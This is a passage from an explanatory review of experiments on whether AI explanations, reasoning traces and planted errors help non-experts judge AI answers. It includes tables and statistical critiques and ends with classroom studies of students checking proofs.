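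People followed the AI more when it gave a rationale, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation. In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in a later version, only recommendations without a rationale led to an improvement. Rationales made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject a proposal, including proposals that a panel of experts wanted to keep. Wright quotes the researchers as saying that rationales suppress "productive overrides", when a reviewer correctly goes against the AI.

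The size of this effect is less clear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the study, says that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% for people who didn't see its recommendations. If those second-hand figures are accurate, most of the AI's influence came from its recommendation, and the rationale mattered mainly for rejections. "Right" is also a weaker standard here than in a fact-checking study, because it means agreeing with the panel, which could be mistaken about which projects will succeed. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for philanthropic workflows* reports that AI help brought reviewers closer to the experts' evaluations and that novices gained the most, but it doesn't say how much of this came from the rationales.

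### Does it help if checking is cheap?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) account for mixed results like these by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by checking, so an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. For example, finding a way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall.

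Put as arithmetic, a check is worth making when

P(answer is wrong) × P(check finds the error) × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

where the first probability is the reader's own estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is wrong, a check would find the error 80% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her 20 minutes. Checking saves her 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 minutes on average, so a three-minute check is worth it. If a good-looking explanation persuades her that the chance of an error is only 10%, the saving drops to 1.6 minutes and she should skip the check. An explanation can therefore reduce checking even if it makes checking somewhat easier. The fall in follow-up questions in Kim and colleagues' study looks like this, and so does the fall in the number of documents that Warren's participants opened.

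Several of the results fit the account. The errors people caught in ChatGPT's explanations were often contradictions, and comparing two numbers in the same paragraph takes very little effort. The drop-out predictions and innovation proposals were harder to check. A list of the data that counted most doesn't help anyone verify whether a student will graduate, and no quick check will settle whether a new health project deserves support. In both tasks, explanations made people follow the AI more without clearly improving their decisions.

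Other results fit less well. If making answers easy to check were enough to prevent overreliance, far fewer than 70% of judgments in Kim and colleagues' study should have agreed with the self-contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, so participants may not have checked because they had nothing to gain from it. Someone choosing a medical treatment has much more at stake and might read more carefully. But then the experiments would exaggerate overreliance on answers both with and without explanations, and it isn't obvious that explanations would do any better by comparison.

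Si and colleagues' last group saw ChatGPT's explanation beside the Wikipedia paragraphs, with citations linking the two, which should have made checking easier. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly more than people who had only the paragraphs, so they evidently did the reading. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much by itself, but it's the opposite of what should happen if an explanation simply helps people work through the evidence.

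The account is also easy to defend after the fact, because if an explanation doesn't help, supporters can always say that checking still took too much effort or that the stakes were too low. A fair test has to measure the effort of checking before looking at the results, for example by timing how long people take to find an error once they are told there is one. None of the experiments on chatbot explanations described here did this.

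How hard an explanation is to check also depends on who is checking it. Digital Health Insights, a news site, describes a study of AI help with skin conditions in which the explanations often relied on unclear features of the image. They sounded plausible enough to convince someone without clinical knowledge, but trained clinicians were more resistant when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. A clinician can look at the image again to see whether the feature is there, while a layperson would first have to learn some dermatology.

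This limits how much quick checks can help the patient choosing between the two treatments. She can confirm the chatbot's sums in seconds, but the explanation gives her no easy way to find out which patients received which treatment. If the chatbot had listed recovery rates separately for severe and mild cases, she could have seen the mistake, but then it probably would not have recommended B.

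## Experiments that show the model's step-by-step reasoning

The explanations in most of the experiments above were a paragraph long and made a tidy case for the answer. A reasoning trace is usually longer and messier, with false starts, repeated checks and remarks that something looks wrong. Seeing this might help a non-expert, who can notice hesitation even if she can't follow the mathematics. The trace might also make her trust an answer because it seems to have taken so much work.

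### Exam problems that few readers could solve

Palod and colleagues tested raw traces on people who had few other ways to judge the answers. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The graduates could follow the vocabulary, but most couldn't solve problems this hard. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

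The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw R1's raw trace, and the third saw another model's summary of the trace, in under 250 words. The fourth saw a justification that a different DeepSeek model wrote afterwards, when told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

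In one calculus problem, the trace contains a shortcut for integrals of that type, a doubt about whether the shortcut always holds, a proof that it does, and then the rest of the integration line by line. The summary keeps the shortcut but replaces the integration with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations". The summary is much quicker to read, but readers can't check the missing calculation. The answer was right, and the arguments against it only list mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting −1 for an integral that equals 1.

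Palod and colleagues report recall, which is the right-acceptance rate, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The wrong-acceptance rate follows from these. With the trace, people accepted 76 of every 100 right answers, and 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right. So for every 100 right and 100 wrong answers they saw, they accepted about 131, including 55 wrong ones. The table gives the results for all five groups, with d′ (discrimination) calculated from the two acceptance rates.

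| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | False trust (share of accepted answers that are wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.58 | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 43.6% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| For and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

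Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 2. If it had only made people more willing to accept answers, without changing how well they told right from wrong (a d′ of 0.19), they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers instead of 55%.

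The researchers also write that traces and justifications increased false trust, but in their results false trust was highest in the group with no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but knowledge was equally limited in the other four groups. They say that only the group shown for-and-against arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group shown the answer alone. But in a second table in the paper, which has slightly different figures, the summary group also did both, accepting 66.0% of right answers (against 60.4% with the answer alone) and 51.0% of wrong ones (against 54.2%). The trace group did too, though it accepted only 0.2 points fewer wrong answers.

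The trace is still not a good safeguard. People who read it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and on average they judged only about 0.5 more problems out of eight correctly than people who saw the answer alone.

Even that small gain may be due to chance. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, but with roughly 190 judgments per condition, the margin of error is about 10 points. The trace could have lowered accuracy by 3 points or raised it by 17. The difference in d′ is 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.90. Both intervals assume that every judgment was independent, but each person made eight, and four of the problems were the same for everyone, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A study would need about 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points. The results therefore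 can't establish whether traces are informative, let alone how the four kinds of explanation rank.

### Readers who couldn't solve the problem

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The next table shows how accurately each group judged the answers.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
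|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation. The other two columns matter more here because they describe non-experts, who did slightly worse than chance with the answer alone. Their accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation. For readers who couldn't solve the problem, the trace had both the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9% for for-and-against arguments), although Palod and colleagues recommend the arguments for these readers. Some of these subgroups may be tiny. For example, 7 correct judgments out of 11 would give 63.6%, and 10 out of 13 would give 76.9%.

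Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In the trace group, readers called the trace helpful in 113 of 200 judgments (a count calculated from the published percentages). In those cases, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. In the other 87, they accepted 53% of the right answers and only 22% of the wrong ones. So any benefit from the trace came mostly from readers who found it unhelpful. Perhaps they had noticed confusion in the text. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have decided that the answer was wrong and then marked the reasoning down.

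Readers called the justification helpful in 83.0% of judgments and the trace helpful in 56.5%. The question was about how the model had reached its answer, but the justification came from a different model that had played no part in reaching it.

Adding the case against an answer seems mainly to make readers more cautious. Compared with the one-sided justification, the for-and-against arguments lowered acceptance of right answers from 75% to 68% and of wrong ones from 58% to 47%, while d′ rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. Si and colleagues' participants reacted similarly when ChatGPT argued both sides of a claim, and their d′ hardly changed (0.74 to 0.76). The extra caution could still suit someone like the patient, who has a lot to lose from a wrong answer.

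### Larger and smaller trials

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems like those on the American law-school admission test, with an AI that answered five of them correctly. Participants saw either the AI's answer alone, its full reasoning before the answer, or a summary of its reasoning alongside the answer. In a plan filed before the study (a preregistration), the researchers predicted that seeing either form of reasoning would improve people's scores.

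People who saw summaries of the model's reasoning scored about the same as people who saw only the answer, though they trusted the system more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw full reasoning traces scored lower. All three groups overestimated how many problems they had solved, the full-trace group most of all. In a further analysis, the researchers linked this overestimation to how pleasant people found the system rather than to how much they trusted it.

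The poor result for full traces is hard to interpret. The answers and summaries came from GPT-5, but its raw traces aren't available, so the researchers took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable OpenAI model. They chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but one model's reasoning may still be harder to read than the other's. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither problem, and its result is consistent with the small difference Palod and colleagues found between the same two conditions (56.2% and 53.8%). The two studies didn't measure quite the same outcome, however. A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so people's scores on these problems depended on their own reasoning as well as on how well they judged the AI's.

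Two small studies had more favourable results. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), in *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display on the Effective Use of LLM-based Analytics*, gave 84 people a prototype assistant for analysing data. Seeing its chain of thought improved "representational fidelity", roughly how accurate a picture users get from the system. The researchers also found signs that it indirectly helped with the task itself. Reasoning may be easier to use here because users can compare the steps of an analysis with what they asked for. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust someone or something, with and without step-by-step explanations from a model. Explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. But people can become more accurate simply by following a model that is usually right, and the reported figures don't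 separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's judgments about tutoring. Written AI reasoning significantly increased overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. Working tutors overrelied less than people recruited online when they saw the AI's suggestion alone. They also overrelied less when it came with both highlighting and reasoning, accepting 71.8% of wrong suggestions, against 83.9% for the online group. With written reasoning alone, the rates were 75.0% and 79.7%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. These figures don't show whether the reasoning also led people to accept more of the AI's correct suggestions.

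### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A non-expert may have facts that the AI lacks. The patient, for instance, might know that her case is severe but not have mentioned it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in an experiment with 752 people acting as hiring managers.

Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit decided which candidates were good hires. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates from their education and experience alone. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have that score. For each candidate, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice.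 They received a small payment for each correct decision.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group watched brief reasoning appear word by word. A third watched extensive reasoning, which reached the same recommendation in three ways. The brief reasoning included only the first of these.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, personality fit known | Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit |
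|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People sensibly followed the AI less often when they had information about personality fit that it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning still followed it about 4 percentage points more often than those who didn't, even though that reasoning could not have taken personality fit into account. The amount of reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement, and showing two more lines of reasoning for the same recommendation barely increased it.

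Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning crowds out what people know. The agreement figures support this, but the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows accuracy in the second 20 decisions minus accuracy in the first 20, and the researchers say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20, when following the AI was a good policy. Because a group that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve, some of the shortfall of 2 to 3 points may reflect better early decisions rather than worse later ones. Even without reasoning, people agreed with the AI in almost nine of every ten early decisions, so agreement could not rise much.

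The researchers also told everyone exactly what the AI was missing, which doesn't happen in most chatbot use. The patient might not realize that the severity of her case matters, and five orderly steps that never mention it give her no reason to bring it up.

### What visible thinking suggests to readers

Text labelled as thinking can raise trust even when it contains no reasons. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot replied, two groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds. One group's panel contained a statement about giving expert guidance based on evidence, and the other's contained a statement about being supportive and not judging. A third group saw no panel. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups.

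People who saw the statement about expertise rated the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for how well it understood them and how much they trusted it, compared with 61.7 for people who saw no panel. They did not rate its competence significantly higher. One participant said the panel confirmed that the information came from sources the chatbot considered reliable, although the panel contained only a statement of intent. Another saw the processing time as a reason for confidence.

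The effect didn't always favour the chatbot. Some participants said the panel had led them to expect a thorough, personal answer, and they were disappointed by one or two sentences of ordinary advice. Cox and colleagues studied participants' impressions and didn't test whether the advice was good, so their results don't show whether anyone could tell good advice from bad.

A single sentence can also change what people do. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI's answer and its reasoning. Half the time the reasoning contained a mistake, but the answer stayed the same. In one example the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, after reasoning that begins by placing the city in California. People adopted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. (Since the flaw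 didn't change the answer, this isn't a comparison of right and wrong answers.)

The researchers also varied the last sentence of the reasoning. People adopted the answer 96% of the time when that sentence expressed confidence, 91% when it was missing and 84% when it expressed doubt. The sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but it shifted people's decisions at least as much as a real mistake did. Showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference, but each of those groups had 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

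Making reasoning more pleasant to read does not necessarily make it more useful for judging answers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided a model's working into self-contained steps, linked to show how they depended on each other. People found this version more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. However, Lim and colleagues found that the formats people liked best, such as a plan followed by its execution, were not the best for helping them find mistakes.

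Readers also seem to learn little from a trace about how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which earlier steps in a trace had influenced later ones, and compared their choices with measurements of what happened when the text was changed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most people agreed, the majority's choice was correct only 42% of the time. A reader who can't check the steps, and trusts the answer because the model seems to have worked carefully, is therefore probably relying on a mistaken idea of how the model reached it.

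## Experiments that plant errors in AI reasoning

A person who rejects a wrong answer may have found the mistake behind it or may only have felt suspicious, and the experiments above rarely show which. When a model makes its own mistakes, an expert first has to work out where the reasoning failed, and it may have failed in several places. Researchers can avoid this by planting an error themselves, then asking people whether anything is wrong and, in some studies, where. They also show people unchanged reasoning to measure how often readers report errors that aren't there.

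The drawback is that a planted error may be easier to find than a real one. Suppose a researcher changed the 82 in the chatbot's third step to 28. The chatbot would then recommend the treatment with fewer recoveries, and the patient could notice this without knowing any medicine. The chatbot's own mistake, in step 4, is consistent with the steps around it. A planted error is inserted into an argument that worked without it, whereas a model often builds its later steps on its own mistakes. Researchers also need errors they can define and locate, so they tend to leave out arguments that depend on a bad assumption throughout.

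### Short traces on easy problems

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5. The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles, and questions that required combining facts from supplied passages. From 140 candidates, the researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in six different formats. The reasoning averaged about four steps per problem, and for nine of the problems the researchers planted a single error in it, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

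In the error-finding task, each participant got one problem and saw all six versions of the reasoning, some of which contained an error. For each version, they named the step with the error, said there was none, or said they couldn't tell.

One format was a plain chain of thought. In Plan-and-Solve, the model makes a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it splits the problem into smaller questions, and in Buffer of Thoughts, it applies a general template for that type of problem. The majority-vote format uses the answer that most of several attempts reached. For the direct format, the researchers didn't ask GPT-5 for any reasoning, but its replies still contained steps in which they could plant an error.

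| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Right step found, when the reader named a step | False alarms on sound traces | Votes for most helpful format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
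| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

Overall, people flagged 94% of the flawed traces and 14% of the sound ones (counting "couldn't tell" as a flag). That gives a d′ of about 2.65, while the highest in the earlier tables was 1.03. People noticed almost every error in every format, but how well they could locate the errors varied by format.

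With so few traces per format, some of these differences mean little. For example, five people raised false alarms with Plan-and-Solve and two did with the plain format. The difference in finding the right step is more convincing. If the two formats were equally good, a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. But six formats give 15 pairs to compare, and one pair may well look different by luck. Perhaps a false premise in a plan reappears when the plan is carried out, and readers point to the wrong one of the two bad steps.

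In the fact-based questions, the researchers planted errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other formats didn't allow a clean edit. Those two formats are therefore hard to compare with the rest. This doesn't affect the gap between Plan-and-Solve and the plain format in locating errors, since all the flawed traces in both came from arithmetic and logic problems.

The gap that Lim and colleagues report between the formats people prefer and the formats that help them is not clear-cut. People preferred Plan-and-Solve to the plain chain of thought by only two votes, and their answers to more specific questions were fairly accurate. The largest group (16 people) said the plain chain of thought made wrong steps easiest to detect, and it had the fewest false alarms. Least-to-Most was the most common choice (13 people) for seeing where the reasoning went wrong, and it came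 second on that measure.

When people had located the error, they chose the right description of it, such as a wrong calculation or a wrong assumption, in only 43 of 109 cases. The study's design may explain this, because someone who sees six versions of one problem can notice that a number differs in one of them and point to it without working out what went wrong. A chatbot user normally sees only one version, so they can't make that comparison.

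In 148 of 153 cases, people who named a step in a flawed trace also said that the error affected the final answer. That assumption is less safe for a model than for a person doing sums on paper, since the model that Jia and Mu tested recovered from nearly all altered numbers in easy arithmetic problems.

### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

Readers missed many more errors in an experiment on moral judgments. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, a picture and a short description of a social situation. Participants also saw a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person saw only one case, so nobody could compare versions.

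The researchers started with reasoning that they and an AI checker had judged sound, then planted one of three flaws in it. They deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on, reversed a claim so that it contradicted another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

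Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound cases. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for these false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. The patient has this problem because the chatbot never mentioned how severe the cases were. But leaving out a step isn't always a fault. People often omit obvious premises, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have filled the gap themselves and seen nothing wrong.

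The verdict strongly affected whether people reported errors. For each situation, the researchers prepared one version with the verdict the source dataset labels correct and another with the opposite verdict. The trust scale runs from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, correct verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
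| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported far more errors in sound reasoning. They became more willing to report errors, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. For contradictions, d′, a measure of that ability, was about 1.9 when the verdict was correct and 1.5 when it was wrong.

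The 27% may not all have been false alarms, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict should contain a false premise or an invalid step. The researchers checked for missing steps, contradictions, invented details and a coherent path to the verdict, but an argument could pass all four checks and still start from a false moral premise. Moral verdicts may be wrong without such a flaw, since two people can accept the same facts and weigh them differently, but then "wrong" means only that the verdict disagrees with the dataset.

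Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. People gave the system an average trust rating of 3.10 for a correct verdict with contradictory reasoning, and 1.97 for a wrong verdict with sound reasoning. Across all participants, trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82. But trust was also related to error detection. When the reasoning was flawed, people who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. The second figure is close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, as one would expect if those people thought the reasoning was sound. Park and colleagues therefore go too far in describing both trust and agreement as decoupled from error detection.

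It is also reasonable to distrust a system that seems to have just reached the wrong conclusion. Most adults have their own views about whether it is acceptable to push into a queue, so they can judge a moral verdict without relying on the argument for it. The patient has no such view about treatments A and B, so she can't use disagreement with the answer as a warning. The experiment doesn't show how she would respond to the reasoning without that warning.

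The researchers also varied the tone by swapping a few words, using ones like "definitely" and "obvious" to sound confident and ones like "might" and "seems" to sound hedged. People reported an error 40.5% of the time when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. Tone had no measurable effect on trust or agreement, although Sun and colleagues found that a closing sentence of doubt made people less likely to adopt an answer.

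Park and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That may be right, but the averages seem to include sound cases as well as flawed ones, since people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed cases, which is higher than the figure for any of the three tones. If so, part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but the published averages don't show whether it also made them worse at telling flawed cases from sound ones.

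Missing steps matter more if models often leave steps out. The researchers collected reasoning from six models, had GPT-5.2 classify the errors, and found that missing steps were the most common type, at roughly 56–68%. The paper gives this as a share of all the reasoning examined, but it may be a share of the errors, because when the researchers tried three differently worded prompts on GPT-5.2, they found errors of any kind in only 19–26% of its reasoning. The percentage also depends on what an AI judge counts as a necessary step.

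### Right answers with wrong explanations

People who accept a correct answer may still misunderstand why it is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs on their own, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more on their own. The AI always named the right style, but for one group it added an explanation that attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

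| Help with the twelve photographs | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Change from first test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

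People could open a description of each style at any time to check what the AI had written. Because all the AI's answers were right, the accuracy of the helped groups is also the share of right answers they accepted. They accepted 86.0% when the explanation was wrong and 92.5% when it was correct, a statistically significant difference. So people reacted a little to the quality of the explanation, and doing so lowered their accuracy when the explanation was wrong.

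The paper describes a misinformation effect, in which wrong explanations left people less able to do the task themselves. The evidence for this is weak. Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the group with wrong explanations had started from a lower score. That group improved almost as much as the other two groups that had AI help. All three groups did much worse once the help stopped, as expected, because the AI had been giving them the right answers. People may also have learned from the twelve correctly labelled photographs alone and ignored the explanations.

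There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected what people believed about the styles. Participants described each style in their own words, and GPT scored the descriptions, agreeing fairly well with two human raters. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers, which was barely statistically significant. They also scored lower than those who had seen correct explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

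A chatbot user can therefore be right about the answer and still be misled by the explanation. If the patient had read a correct recommendation of treatment A with a bad argument, she would have chosen well but might then have passed the bad argument on to her sister. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a related study of bird identification with 136 people, also found that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

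### Why error finding can look excellent or poor

Lim's participants flagged 94% of flawed traces, but Palod's did little better than chance when they judged answers to hard science problems. The studies differ in several ways, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time with the same planted errors, so we can only say how each one probably contributes to the gap.

One is length, because a longer argument has more steps that can raise a false alarm. The plain format's false-alarm rate of 7.7% over about four steps is roughly 2% per step, if each step is equally likely to raise a doubt. That is the rate assumed earlier for a careful reader, who would doubt at least one step in 64% of sound 50-step arguments. At the Plan-and-Solve rate of 19.2%, or about 5% per step, she would doubt at least one step in 93% of them. A reader could be as careful with a long trace as the students in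 Lim's study were with a short one and still learn much less from her doubts.

The problems were also much easier. One of the examples that Lim and colleagues gave GPT-5 was to work out how much of $23 is left after buying five bagels at $3 each. A university student can solve such a problem without the AI and check every line of its solution, so the participants weren't non-experts on these questions. The arithmetic results mainly show how well people find mistakes when they pay attention and know the subject. Most of Palod's participants, by contrast, couldn't solve the problems they saw.

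Being told to look for errors probably also helps people find them. In Kim's study, people accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. When Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes in 69% of the contradictory cases. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and some of Kim's participants may have noticed the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway. But chatbot users usually want an answer and aren't looking for errors.

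AI judges given the same kind of task performed very differently depending on their instructions. When Park and colleagues asked a judge only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they described the three types of flaw, it caught 79% without raising more false alarms on sound reasoning. When they told it to check whether a necessary premise was missing, it caught 90% but also found fault with half of the sound reasoning. People may not respond to instructions in the same way, and a reader rarely knows in advance which kind of mistake to look for.

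Participants in the moral-judgment study failed to notice most of the missing steps, even with a short argument and a direct question about errors. The patient also has only five steps to read, and a friend could warn her that one of them is wrong. She might then suspect step 4, but to explain the error she would have to think to ask which patients had received which treatment.

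## Classroom studies of students checking proofs and worked solutions

Students partway through a course are between Lim's participants, who could solve their problems unaided, and Palod's, who mostly couldn't. They know the terms and some of the facts, and their teachers know which answers are right. Long before chatbots existed, researchers in mathematics education were studying how such students check arguments.

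The classroom studies often used proofs, which should be a favourable case for judging an answer by its reasoning. A proof is supposed to contain everything needed to establish its conclusion, so a reader who knows the definitions shouldn't have to take the author's word for anything.

### Four arguments about multiples of three

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates, four majoring in mathematics and four training to teach it in secondary schools, a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number. The students thought aloud and said whether each argument was a proof. One argument was sound but clumsily written, another was full of algebra mistakes, a third jumped straight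 to the conclusion, and the fourth argued backwards.

After a first reading, 15 of the 32 judgments were correct, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as no better than chance, but 15 of the 23 definite verdicts (65%) were right. That is too few correct verdicts to rule out guessing, but it doesn't show that the students were guessing.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) later gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. The table shows how many people in each study accepted each argument as a proof, with "unsure" counted as not accepting.

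| Argument | Selden's students, at first (of 8) | Selden's students, at the end (of 8) | Loughborough students (of 18) | Mathematicians (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but clumsy | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Full of algebra mistakes | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Jumps to the conclusion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Argues backwards | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Across both groups of students, counting first verdicts for Selden's, 16 of 26 accepted the sound argument and 15 accepted the backwards one. They did much better with the argument that jumped to its conclusion, which only five accepted. One of Selden's students said she could follow it up to the jump but couldn't see how the writer got from there to the conclusion. Park's participants overlooked most of the missing steps in moral arguments, but the researchers had removed one sentence from a longer chain, whereas this argument had almost nothing between its starting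 point and its conclusion.

The mathematicians rejected both of the clearly mistaken arguments but disagreed about the other two. Five of the 12 accepted the argument that skipped a step, probably because they knew a standard fact that fills the gap (a prime number that divides a product of numbers must divide at least one of them). Five rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider sound, in at least one case because the writer had explained it badly. So even in mathematics, experts don't always agree on which arguments are right.

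### An argument that runs backwards

Here is a clearer version of the fourth argument, with 4 in place of 3 and *n* standing for any positive whole number.

Claim: if *n*² is a multiple of 4, then *n* is a multiple of 4.

1. Suppose that *n* is a multiple of 4.
2. Then *n* = 4*k*, where *k* is a whole number.
3. So *n*² = 16*k*² = 4 × 4*k*².
4. So *n*² is a multiple of 4.
5. Therefore, if *n*² is a multiple of 4, then *n* is a multiple of 4.

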